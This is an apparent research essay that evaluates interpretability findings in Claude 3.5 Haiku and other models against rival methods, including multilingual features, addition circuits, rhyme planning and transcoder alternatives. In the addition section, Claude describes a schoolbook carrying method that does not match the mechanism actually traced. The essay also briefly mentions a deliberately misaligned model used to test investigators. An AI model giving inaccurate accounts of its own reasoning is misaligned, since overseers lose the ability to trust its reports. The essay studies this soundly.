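| English words appear in the middle layers while the model writes another language | Conflicts | Fits | Fits poorly |
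| English vectors steer other languages best | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts |
| Shared middle layers form without English or any other main language | Conflicts | Fits poorly | Fits |

The description "shared concepts with English as the default" fits all four rows. It may well be right for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it fits because it combines two positions that researchers already held.

### The five questions applied to shared features

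1. What exactly is the claim? For the opposite of "small", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same features in English, French and Chinese, and separate features select the output language. The intervention predictions about meaning and language succeeded. The transfer prediction, that sharing extends to other languages and models, held in models trained on five languages. The broader claim about scale compares only two models.

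2. Who stated it before looking? Templeton, Wendler, Brinkmann and their colleagues had all reported shared concepts or features before March 2025. Wendler and colleagues had also described the bias towards English. The changed answers in the swap experiments are use-novel. No dated forecast of the scale result is on record.

3. Did it follow from the hard core? No, since a model with separate French and Chinese circuits would also compute with features. The idea that similar features and circuits recur across models does imply that other multilingual models should have shared middle layers. Harrasse and colleagues confirmed this, although earlier studies had already made it likely.

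4. How likely was it on earlier evidence? Shared features were very likely, perhaps 0.9 for a reader who knew the 2024 work, so finding them again added little. That features from an English prompt would change the meaning of a Chinese answer without changing its language was less certain, though English steering vectors had already worked in other languages. The increase with scale was the least predictable result, and it also has the weakest evidence.

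5. Who tested it, and by what different means? Before March 2025, separate teams had used the logit lens, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. Afterwards, Harrasse and colleagues tested the idea in models they had trained themselves, with no authors from Anthropic but with the same kind of transcoder. Their model without English is the most informative follow-up, because it could have shown that shared features depend on a dominant language. Jermyn and Gurnee checked the overlap measure from inside Anthropic.

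## Worked example: addition by parallel heuristics

Five months before Anthropic published its graphs, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each narrow down the answer a little. Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 has the same main idea. Other researchers thought that models follow a single geometric procedure instead, so the graphs published in March 2025 could in principle have supported one existing account over another.

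### Rules or rotations?

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, had identified which parts of a model are involved in arithmetic. Attention layers bring the two numbers to the last token, and the MLP layers there produce the answer. They did not establish how the MLP layers compute the sum.

Nikankin and colleagues looked inside those layers in four models, concentrating on Meta's Llama3-8B. About 200 neurons in each middle or late layer, some 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for correct answers. When the researchers plotted a neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem, they often saw an identifiable pattern. One neuron is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. On 226 − 68, many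 such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest.

The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of this kind, then tested the labels. For each problem, they decided which rules should apply using only its numbers and the correct answer, and removed neurons that followed those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons that followed unrelated rules. They also expected fewer rules to apply to the problems the model got wrong. More did, but those rules raised the score of the right answer slightly less.

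The rival account came from small networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, like the hours on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how one such network places numbers on several circles and adds them by adding their angles. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, reported that language models also rely on Fourier features, patterns that repeat at regular intervals as a number grows. Their main evidence came from a version of GPT-2 with extra training on addition.

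In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, put these ideas together for three models without such extra training. In their account, a model places each number on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and also on a straight line that tracks its size. Together these make a shape like a coiled spring, or helix. On the circle with period $T$, the number $n$ has the angle

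$$\theta_T(n) = 360^\circ \times \frac{n}{T},$$

leaving out full turns. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Their sum is 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the two angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. That circle would be enough by itself if the model were perfectly accurate, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would give 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10 they are 36° apart.

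Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this "Clock" algorithm by replacing a model's internal state for one of the numbers with the state given by the helix formula. This raised the score of the right answer nearly as much as the real state did, but a helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not. They could not isolate the step that combines the two angles, and the answer's helix mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

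Under both accounts, we would expect units that track the last digit, because a rule about the last digit is also a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. The accounts differ on ranges and organisation. A neuron that is active only for answers from 150 to 180 fits easily into a bag of heuristics, but it would take many waves added together to produce such sharp edges. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of separate rules, while the circles of the Clock algorithm belong to one procedure that works the same way for every pair of numbers.

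### How 36 + 59 becomes 95

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found one path that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. The rough path starts with features for adding something near 57. These feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds one for a sum near 92. The exact path uses only the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that combination, which feeds one for sums ending in 5. The researchers call the feature for the combination a lookup feature because it works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums.

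Neither path is enough by itself, since many numbers are near 92 and many end in 5. Let $r$ be the rough estimate and $s$ the true sum. Numbers with the same last digit as $s$ lie ten apart, so $s$ is the one closest to $r$ whenever

$$|r - s| < 5.$$

Here the estimate of 92 is off by 3. It is still closer to 95 than to 85, which is 7 away, or 105, which is 13 away. The model can therefore get the tens digit right from a fairly poor estimate, without carrying.

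When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: 6 + 9 makes 15, carry the 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9. They also traced the answer "95" in that conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process. The mismatch is a good reason not to rely on a model's description of its own methods, but it isn't evidence for the two paths, which need support from experiments.

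In one such experiment, Anthropic's researchers reversed the features for the last digit of 36, which suppressed the exact path and left the rough path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, so the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as the two-path account implies. Adding the remaining 9 to itself would also give a last digit of 8. But when they suppressed the last digit of 59 instead, the model answered 91, while adding the remaining 6 to itself would give a last digit of 2. The idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself therefore fits only one of the two results, and the researchers warn against reading much into it.

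Something like a lookup feature also had to appear, because of the way transcoder features work. A feature becomes active when the total of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose one feature read the last digits of both numbers and was active for every sum ending in 5. It would have to pass the threshold on 6 + 9 and on 2 + 3. Write $u$ for the input from the first digit and $v$ for the input from the second. Then

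$$(u_6 + v_9) + (u_2 + v_3) = (u_6 + v_3) + (u_2 + v_9).$$

If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active on 6 + 3 (which ends in 9) or 2 + 9 (which ends in 1). A transcoder therefore needs an intermediate step to get from the two digits to the last digit of their sum. The experiments show that Claude relies on the features that perform this step, but the claim that some such step exists was unlikely to be wrong.

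### The lookup feature in citations and tables

The result in this case study that comes closest to a prediction is that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text without a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues looked through texts in which the feature was active and found that many had nothing to do with arithmetic exercises.

- In a table of astronomical measurements, earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had started at minute 6. The model predicted that it would end at minute 45.
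- In a table of accounts, the last cost was 26,880 and costs were rising by about 9,000 a month, so the next one began with 35.
- In an academic citation, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995.

These explanations are accommodation. The researchers already knew the feature's label when they looked for a reason why it was active, and a text full of numbers offers many places to find a 6 and a 9. If a passage contains 20 numbers with random last digits, the probability that at least one ends in 6 and at least one in 9 is

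$$1 - 2(0.9)^{20} + (0.8)^{20} \approx 0.77.$$

The researchers also required the next number to end in 5. That would happen by chance about one time in ten, which lowers the probability of a coincidence to about 8%. This is low for a single passage, but not for a few picked from a large collection. They write that there is "often" a reason to expect a 5 when the feature is active, but don't say how often. A count over randomly chosen passages would be more convincing.

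The intervention on the citation tests whether the features carry out addition. The researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9. If the original feature only marked citations, the year should have stayed at 1995 or turned into nonsense. If these features carry out addition, the year should end in 8, with the decade unchanged because other features supply it. The model output 1998. The features could be labelled without this result, so it is use-novel. In a related experiment, suppressing the original feature had little direct effect on the output but changed the year through the features for the sum, so the original feature does more than push the model directly towards a 5.

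Even so, the swap does not show that Claude normally adds when it completes this citation. The feature for 9 and 9 promotes numbers ending in 8, so forcing it to be active might produce 1998 even if the model had memorised the year of volume 36. Changing the citation instead of the model's features would be a harder test. If Claude adds, the feature for 9 and 9 should become active without intervention on volume 39 of *Polymer*. The feature for 6 and 9 should stay inactive on volume 36 of a journal founded in 1964, because the year before the founding ends in 3 rather than 9.

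Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model can use a sum as an intermediate result. When the model was given (4 + 5) * 3, features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards the answer 9. Because the context also called for multiplication, the same features fed others that led to 27. The researchers call the evidence, which comes from the graph, suggestive.

### Months, digits and neurons

Later studies of other models support the claims that models handle the last digit separately and reuse addition outside plain sums, but they give less support to the particular circuit in Claude.

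*Modular Arithmetic* (August 2025) reports that models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. The researchers replaced one group's activity with its activity on a different problem. For example, if a model is about to answer 347 and the other problem's answer is 582, replacing the activity of the units neurons should give 342. In every model tested, for both addition and subtraction, the answer expected from the swap became consistently more likely, and the model often gave it. The other digits hardly changed. This is independent evidence for a separate last-digit path, found without transcoders. It is less clear that these models have anything like Claude's rough path, because the tens and hundreds digits had their own neurons.

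In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it stores the months in a circle and could reach February by moving six places round it.

The experiments could easily have ruled this out. When the researchers copied the internal state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the state from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Two questions with the same month as their answer produced different numbers if the underlying sums differed, such as 3 and 15 for March. A model that only moved around a circle of twelve months could not have distinguished those sums. The same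 held for weekdays and hours.

This is better evidence for the reuse of addition than the citation example, because the researchers tested whole sets of questions and had a specific alternative that could have been right. They used no transcoders, and none of them worked on Anthropic's case studies. But their result concerns one model, and they don't claim the mechanism exists in others.

Feucht and colleagues also help to settle the dispute over whether models add by rules or by rotations. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. Individually, these neurons resemble heuristics, since one fires when two even numbers have an even sum and others respond to patterns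 that repeat every five or ten numbers. Neurons with the same period also combine to indicate the sum's position on a circle, as the Clock algorithm requires. So the two accounts partly describe the same neurons at different levels of detail. Nikankin and colleagues were right about the individual patterns, but calling them a "bag" understates how organised they are in this layer.

The accounts still differ in how each part of the answer arises.

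| Account | Last digit | Size of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Neurons for patterns such as even numbers | Neurons for ranges of numbers |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Adding angles on circles with short periods | The circle with period 100 and the straight line |
| Lindsey and colleagues | A lookup feature for each pair of digits | Features for approximate sums |
| *Modular Arithmetic* | Neurons for the units digit | Separate neurons for tens and hundreds |
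| Feucht and colleagues | Neurons with periods of 2, 5 and 10 | Neurons with periods of 20, 50 and 100 |

The first column matters most for Anthropic's claim about a memorised table. Llama can compute the last digit without one. For example, a sum that is odd and a multiple of 5 must end in 5. Llama's neurons also multiply two totals together, so they avoid the restriction that forces a transcoder to use an intermediate step. Claude may add differently from Llama, or a transcoder may make a process like Llama's look like a table. Outsiders can't check this in Claude, but they could fit a transcoder to Llama-3.1-8B and see whether lookup features appear there.

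The evidence about size is weaker. Most of the fall to 86% came from problems with two large numbers, which suggests that Feucht and colleagues missed some long-period neurons. Long-period neurons are the ones to compare with Claude's rough path.

Anthropic's features may not be fully independent of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues had described. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In later layers, about half of the feature activity came from features that closely match a single neuron, and only these features reappeared reliably when researchers retrained a transcoder from a different starting point. Nikankin and colleagues had found their arithmetic neurons in the middle and late layers. If Claude's transcoder behaves the same way, some of its addition features may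 be copies of neurons. Such features would be less likely to be artefacts of training, but they would also be less of a discovery for anyone who had read the 2024 study.

### The five questions applied to addition

1. What exactly is the claim? On 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of the sum on one path and looks up its last digit on another, and it uses the same lookup feature in other kinds of text. The intervention predictions succeeded for the sum and for the citation. The transfer prediction was that another method would find the same division of labour in another model. It holds for the last digit, while the evidence for a rough estimate of the whole sum is weaker.

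2. Who stated it before looking? Nikankin and colleagues published the idea of parallel heuristics in October 2024, with evidence from four models. Nobody is on record as having predicted that Claude would use an addition feature to date citations, and Anthropic's researchers list the range of contexts among their surprises. The change from 1995 to 1998 is use-novel.

3. Did it follow from the hard core? No. A model that carried digits as schoolchildren do would also compute with features and circuits. An intermediate step such as the lookup follows from the way features add up their inputs, so it would have been safe to predict. The idea that similar circuits recur across models gets partial support, because other models also handle the last digit separately but seem to compute it in a different way.

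4. How likely was it on earlier evidence? A reader of the 2024 study might have given a probability of 0.9 to finding features for ranges and last digits. The reuse in citations was much harder to foresee. The answer 1998 was also a risky outcome, because a disturbance unrelated to addition would have produced a year ending in 8 only about one time in ten.

5. Who tested it, and by what different means? Before March 2025, separate teams had studied addition through individual neurons and through circles fitted to internal states. Afterwards, *Modular Arithmetic* confirmed the separate last digit, and Feucht and colleagues confirmed in Llama that a model can use its addition mechanism for questions that don't look like sums. No outside team has tested the lookup table or the citation result in Claude itself.

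## Whether the findings favour circuit tracing over rival methods

Lakatos judged research programmes against their rivals. Halley's forecast was impressive partly because no other astronomical theory of the time could have matched it. By this standard, the four findings favour circuit tracing only if other methods of looking inside a model would have missed them.

Researchers who use circuit tracing, probes or steering share the assumption that a model's internal states contain representations that people can interpret and that affect its output. If a steering vector changes a rhyme, that supports this assumption but gives no reason to prefer transcoders to steering vectors. A finding may therefore support the shared assumption without favouring circuit tracing. If people already accepted the finding on other evidence, it adds little support for either.

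### What a researcher has to suspect first

The methods differ in how much a researcher has to guess before using them.

| Method | What the researcher chooses in advance | What it has revealed about the four mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | A property to look for and a place to look | Larger models carry the coming rhyme at the newline |
| Activation steering | Two sets of examples that differ in one respect | A change at the end of one line changes the rhyme of the next |
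| Activation patching | Two prompts and a place to copy from | Gemma-3-27B uses a rhyme stored at the newline, and Llama uses ordinary addition to count months |
| Analysis of neurons | A prompt or a type of problem | Models add by combining many simple rules |
| Attribution graphs | A prompt | All four mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Lindsey and colleagues discuss this difference in the joint review of circuit research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published in August 2025. They call probes supervised, because a probe tests for something specific, and attribution graphs unsupervised, because a graph can suggest what to test for. They see the two as complementary, with graphs supplying hypotheses that other methods can check.

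Planning is the best example of this division of labour. Before March 2025, anyone with an open model could have copied its state at a newline from one poem into another, but nobody seems to have done so. Ma and Rui did it more than a year after Anthropic named the newline as the place where Claude stores its rhyme. On this reading, the graphs supplied a hypothesis worth testing, and researchers then tested it with simpler tools.

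A sceptic could reply that the graphs were unnecessary. People had suspected since 2023 that a model might anticipate its rhymes, and the end of a line is an obvious place to look. Patching also takes little enough compute to try at every position. In the joint review, Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey ask whether people could automate the testing of many probes at every relevant layer and position, and whether a language model could guess the causal structure of a task. If either worked, wrong guesses would waste little effort, and Anthropic's argument that guessing multiplies the effort would be much weaker.

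But a search of that kind would have found less. Patching the newline could show that it carries a rhyme, but not that the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" as alternatives. A steering vector for a rhyme family can't separate two words in the same family. The graph showed both candidates, so the researchers could predict which word would appear when they suppressed the other. For planning, I think the graphs did more than save time.

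Researchers had already used simpler tools to make the other three findings: bridge entities, concepts shared between languages, and parallel rules for addition. The graphs added details, such as the separate features for naming a capital and the reuse of an addition lookup feature in citations. The citation result would have been the hardest of these to guess, because nobody had a reason to look for addition there.

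### What other groups reproduced

The joint review is the fullest account of other groups' own implementations of the method. Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen, who wrote the part on replications, say that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, but that some components could not be interpreted and some pieces were missing. Most of the work used small models, and they concede that the mechanisms were often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

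The clearest success was the state-capital case. Anthropic reported that Claude gets from Dallas to Austin both through Texas and by a direct shortcut. The graph for Gemma-2-2B, another company's model, also contained both routes. The mixture therefore seems less likely to be peculiar to one model, though it could still be partly a product of the method.

Hanna and colleagues also tested the separation of meaning from language in the paper introducing their software library, circuit-tracer. They gave Gemma-2-2B the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which it normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the features for Spanish to −2 times their original values while the model wrote, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed but the topic stayed the same, as one would expect from the Claude study. However, they show only one sampled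 continuation.

Hanna and Aaron Mueller also used the method to find features that Anthropic had not reported and that none of the four findings implied. These features, in Llama-3.2-1B, mark where a clause ends. The model uses them on fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. Changing the features changed how the model continued. This is evidence of a productive heuristic in Lakatos's sense, since the method led other people to a new finding.

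Addition was circuit tracing's main failure. The joint review acknowledges that attribution graphs do not recover the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, and instead show lookup features for combinations of digits. Its explanation is that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Transcoders are not trained to preserve the shape in which the model arranges numbers, so they may represent a smooth circle as a list of separate entries.

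The same doubt applies to some rhyme features. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", alongside some for "-ent" itself. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen do not know whether the models really combine several rough features or whether the transcoder has split a single rhyme feature.

Addition is the only finding on which the rival methods imply different mechanisms, so it was the best chance to show that circuit tracing outperforms them. The evidence so far leans against circuit tracing. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds without using a table of digit pairs, and Anthropic's own researchers now say the transcoder may have produced the lookup features.

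One difficulty is that researchers found the helix by comparing many prompts, whereas a graph covers only one. In many other cases, the graph has so many error nodes that they block the important paths.

*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports that four teams also compared types of transcoder, dividing up the work of training and testing eleven of them. Cross-layer transcoders usually scored better than single-layer ones, though not dramatically. The teams also found that a transcoder's predictions can get closer to the model's without researchers being able to trace more of the computation. When they trained one further to match GPT-2's predictions, the gap between its predictions and GPT-2's fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on the usual measure of divergence, but its replacement score, the share of influence that researchers can trace back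 to the prompt, fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

Uptake has been good for a demanding method. Circuit-tracer needs only one prompt, whereas earlier software needed a dataset. Hanna and colleagues got it working on models with up to 14 billion parameters, while the largest model in earlier open-source work had 2 billion. A later release lists transcoders for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and for Gemma-3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, this uptake does not confirm the case studies' findings. In November 2025 Hanna and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet used circuits to study refusals, jailbreaks or misleading explanations systematically, although the original paper had included a case study of each.

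### Circuits without transcoders

Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Transluce, a research laboratory, make the most direct challenge to the transcoder in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. An MLP layer computes each neuron's activity, then multiplies these activities by a matrix to produce the layer's output. Earlier studies used that output, in which the neurons are mixed together, as the baseline. When Arora and his colleagues used the activities instead, their circuits were about a hundred times smaller.

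They measured this on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to choose between "have" and "has". Let $m$ be the amount by which the model prefers the right verb. They kept the neurons in a circuit $C$ as they were, set all the others to their average values, and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If the preference is 5 points in the whole model, 1 point with everything averaged and 4.6 points with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is $3.6/4 = 0.9$. With an improved way of choosing neurons, about 200 were enough for a score near 1, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

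This does not prove that neurons match cross-layer transcoders, because the measured comparison is with sparse autoencoders and the task is grammatical agreement. But Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic had not put neurons through the same tracing procedure as the transcoder features. The Anthropic team's March 2025 baseline picked neurons by how active they were, so readers could not tell how much the transcoder contributed.

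The Transluce team then traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions from the 257 that had a large influence on the answer. These 23 fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The match is less striking than they say, because they knew the six groups beforehand and left out more than nine in ten of the neurons. The labels are also loose. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

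The interventions are better evidence. When the Transluce team suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Lin reports the same kind of change from suppressing transcoder features on Neuronpedia, where the answer became "Albany". Transluce also tested a set of 50 questions about state capitals, and in most cases adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

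The Texas step therefore does not depend on transcoders, which supports the finding but weakens the claim that one needs a transcoder to see it. The study does not count against circuit tracing as a whole, because the Transluce team also froze attention patterns, traced influence backwards from the answer and grouped the results by hand, much as Anthropic had done. They still built a graph, but without a transcoder, so their result counts against the hard core only if the hard core requires features to come from an auxiliary model.

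### What Anthropic used next

Ameisen and colleagues said in March 2025 that they did not expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best long-term abstraction for understanding models. Researchers who disclose their tool's weakness in advance are in a better position than those who discover it when a result goes wrong.

Anthropic's interpretability group soon moved on to other work. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic relay of the group's feed, lists an alternative to transcoders and a method for explaining attention in July 2025, then a study of the geometry of a counting task in October. In December the group shared work on training models to answer questions about their own activations. By 2026 its most prominent new tools produced text rather than graphs.

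One of these appears in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. One turns an internal state into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the versions in the paper recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the original states. The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they sometimes contain false details.

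Anthropic's accompanying announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives convenience as the reason for the change. It says that trained researchers still have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs with care, but does not say that the graphs were wrong.

The researchers introduced the new tool with the carrot couplet, this time in Claude Opus 4.6. The tool's description of the model's internal state at the newline mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house" in the description, converted both versions back into internal states, and added the difference to the model's state at the newline. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd text.

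I would not give much weight to this apparent success in transferring the 2025 finding to a newer model with a method that doesn't use transcoders. Lindsey and Ameisen are among the authors, and the researchers knew which token to examine. Opus 4.6 also completed the couplet with exactly the line that Claude 3.5 Haiku had written. It may have learned that line from discussions of the original study, in which case the "rabbit" at the newline could come from memorization. An unpublished couplet would have avoided this problem. The case is now used as a demonstration, and Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets visitors try a poetry example and a multi-hop one on Llama and Gemma.

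*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a second tool, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in a model's internal state that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. Unlike an attribution graph, it separates what a state generally makes the model more likely to say from how the model uses that state on one prompt.

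The older tools remain in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026 describes sparse-autoencoder features as valuable for studying safety-relevant behaviour and mentions attribution graphs as one thing that can be built from them. It also says that using these features to study long conversations is unwieldy, since even a short conversation can produce thousands of activations.

### Have the circuits led to new predictions?

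None of this later work uses the rhyme, capital, language or addition circuits to predict anything new, beyond expecting the same mechanism in another model. The closest is a small study that derived a new prediction from connections between features, the kind that make up circuits.

In the *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner describe two cross-layer transcoder features that both seemed to represent green. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, only the first affected the answer, because it led to features for naming colours while the second led to features for writing colour codes. They inferred that suppressing the second feature should affect the answer if they asked for the code for green. Suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

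They then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, of which only one in each group changed the model's answer. A language model ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. For a group of $n$ features, the score was

$$\frac{\text{rank of the right feature} - 1}{n - 1},$$

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the usual examples of text that activates a feature, the score was 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the connections improved it to 0.381, and adding the words that each feature promotes as well brought it to 0.355. In a group of five, that puts the right feature between second and third place on average.

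The colour-code result is use-novel, and the ranking test could easily have shown no improvement. Both results suggest that the connections, which circuit tracing adds to a sparse autoencoder, contain information that a list of features lacks. But the gain is modest, the sample is ten groups, and the researchers ask readers to treat these updates as preliminary.

Work with the Jacobian lens led to a bolder prediction. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training what it would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the original, uninterrupted situations, and mostly reverted when they removed the representations the training had introduced. Few people would have expected this result without the theory,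 so it is closer to Lakatos's ideal than anything in the four case studies. But the theory rests on the new lens, not on the 2025 circuits.

### Progress or protection?

Lakatos's standard allows researchers to change tools as long as the new ones lead to new facts. The colour-code experiment and the reflection training both tested something new, so the wider view that models contain interpretable causal representations has better support than it did in March 2025.

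It is less clear that the hard core of circuit tracing has stayed the same. The Jacobian lens retains the idea that a model's state is a sum of sparsely active features. A natural language autoencoder describes one state without using features or showing which earlier states produced it, so researchers who rely on it can learn what a model represents but not the steps it took. If those tools replaced graphs entirely, the claim that models compute through readable circuits would survive only because researchers had stopped testing it, which would be harder to notice than defending the claim by blaming the transcoder for a failed experiment.

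Gemma-3-27B would be a good model for testing how much the graphs themselves contribute. Among open models, it has the best evidence of a rhyme stored at the newline, and circuit-tracer now supports it. One team could make graphs for fifty unpublished couplets and record a prediction for each of which word will replace the planned rhyme when they suppress it. A second team could make the same predictions using probes, steering and patching, and a third using circuits made of neurons. If the transcoder graphs gave the most accurate predictions, the result would support Anthropic's method in particular. If the neuron circuits did as well, it would support circuit tracing but not the need for transcoders. If probes and patching did as well, the graphs would be unnecessary even in their best case.

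In the joint review, Nanda and Lindsey suggest a broader comparison that measures how long researchers using different tools take to explain a new behaviour correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar comparison with automated investigators, and those that had natural language autoencoders were better than the baselines at finding why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. Including attribution graphs in such a comparison would show whether their extra detail is worth the hours it takes.

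Every tool so far leaves something unexplained, either as error nodes or as variation that a written description fails to capture. The hard core itself would be under threat if researchers kept improving their tools and the behaviour they wanted to explain still depended on what the tools left unexplained. Each failure could be the fault of the latest tool, but after enough of them the simpler explanation would be that much of what a model does is not made of parts that people can name.
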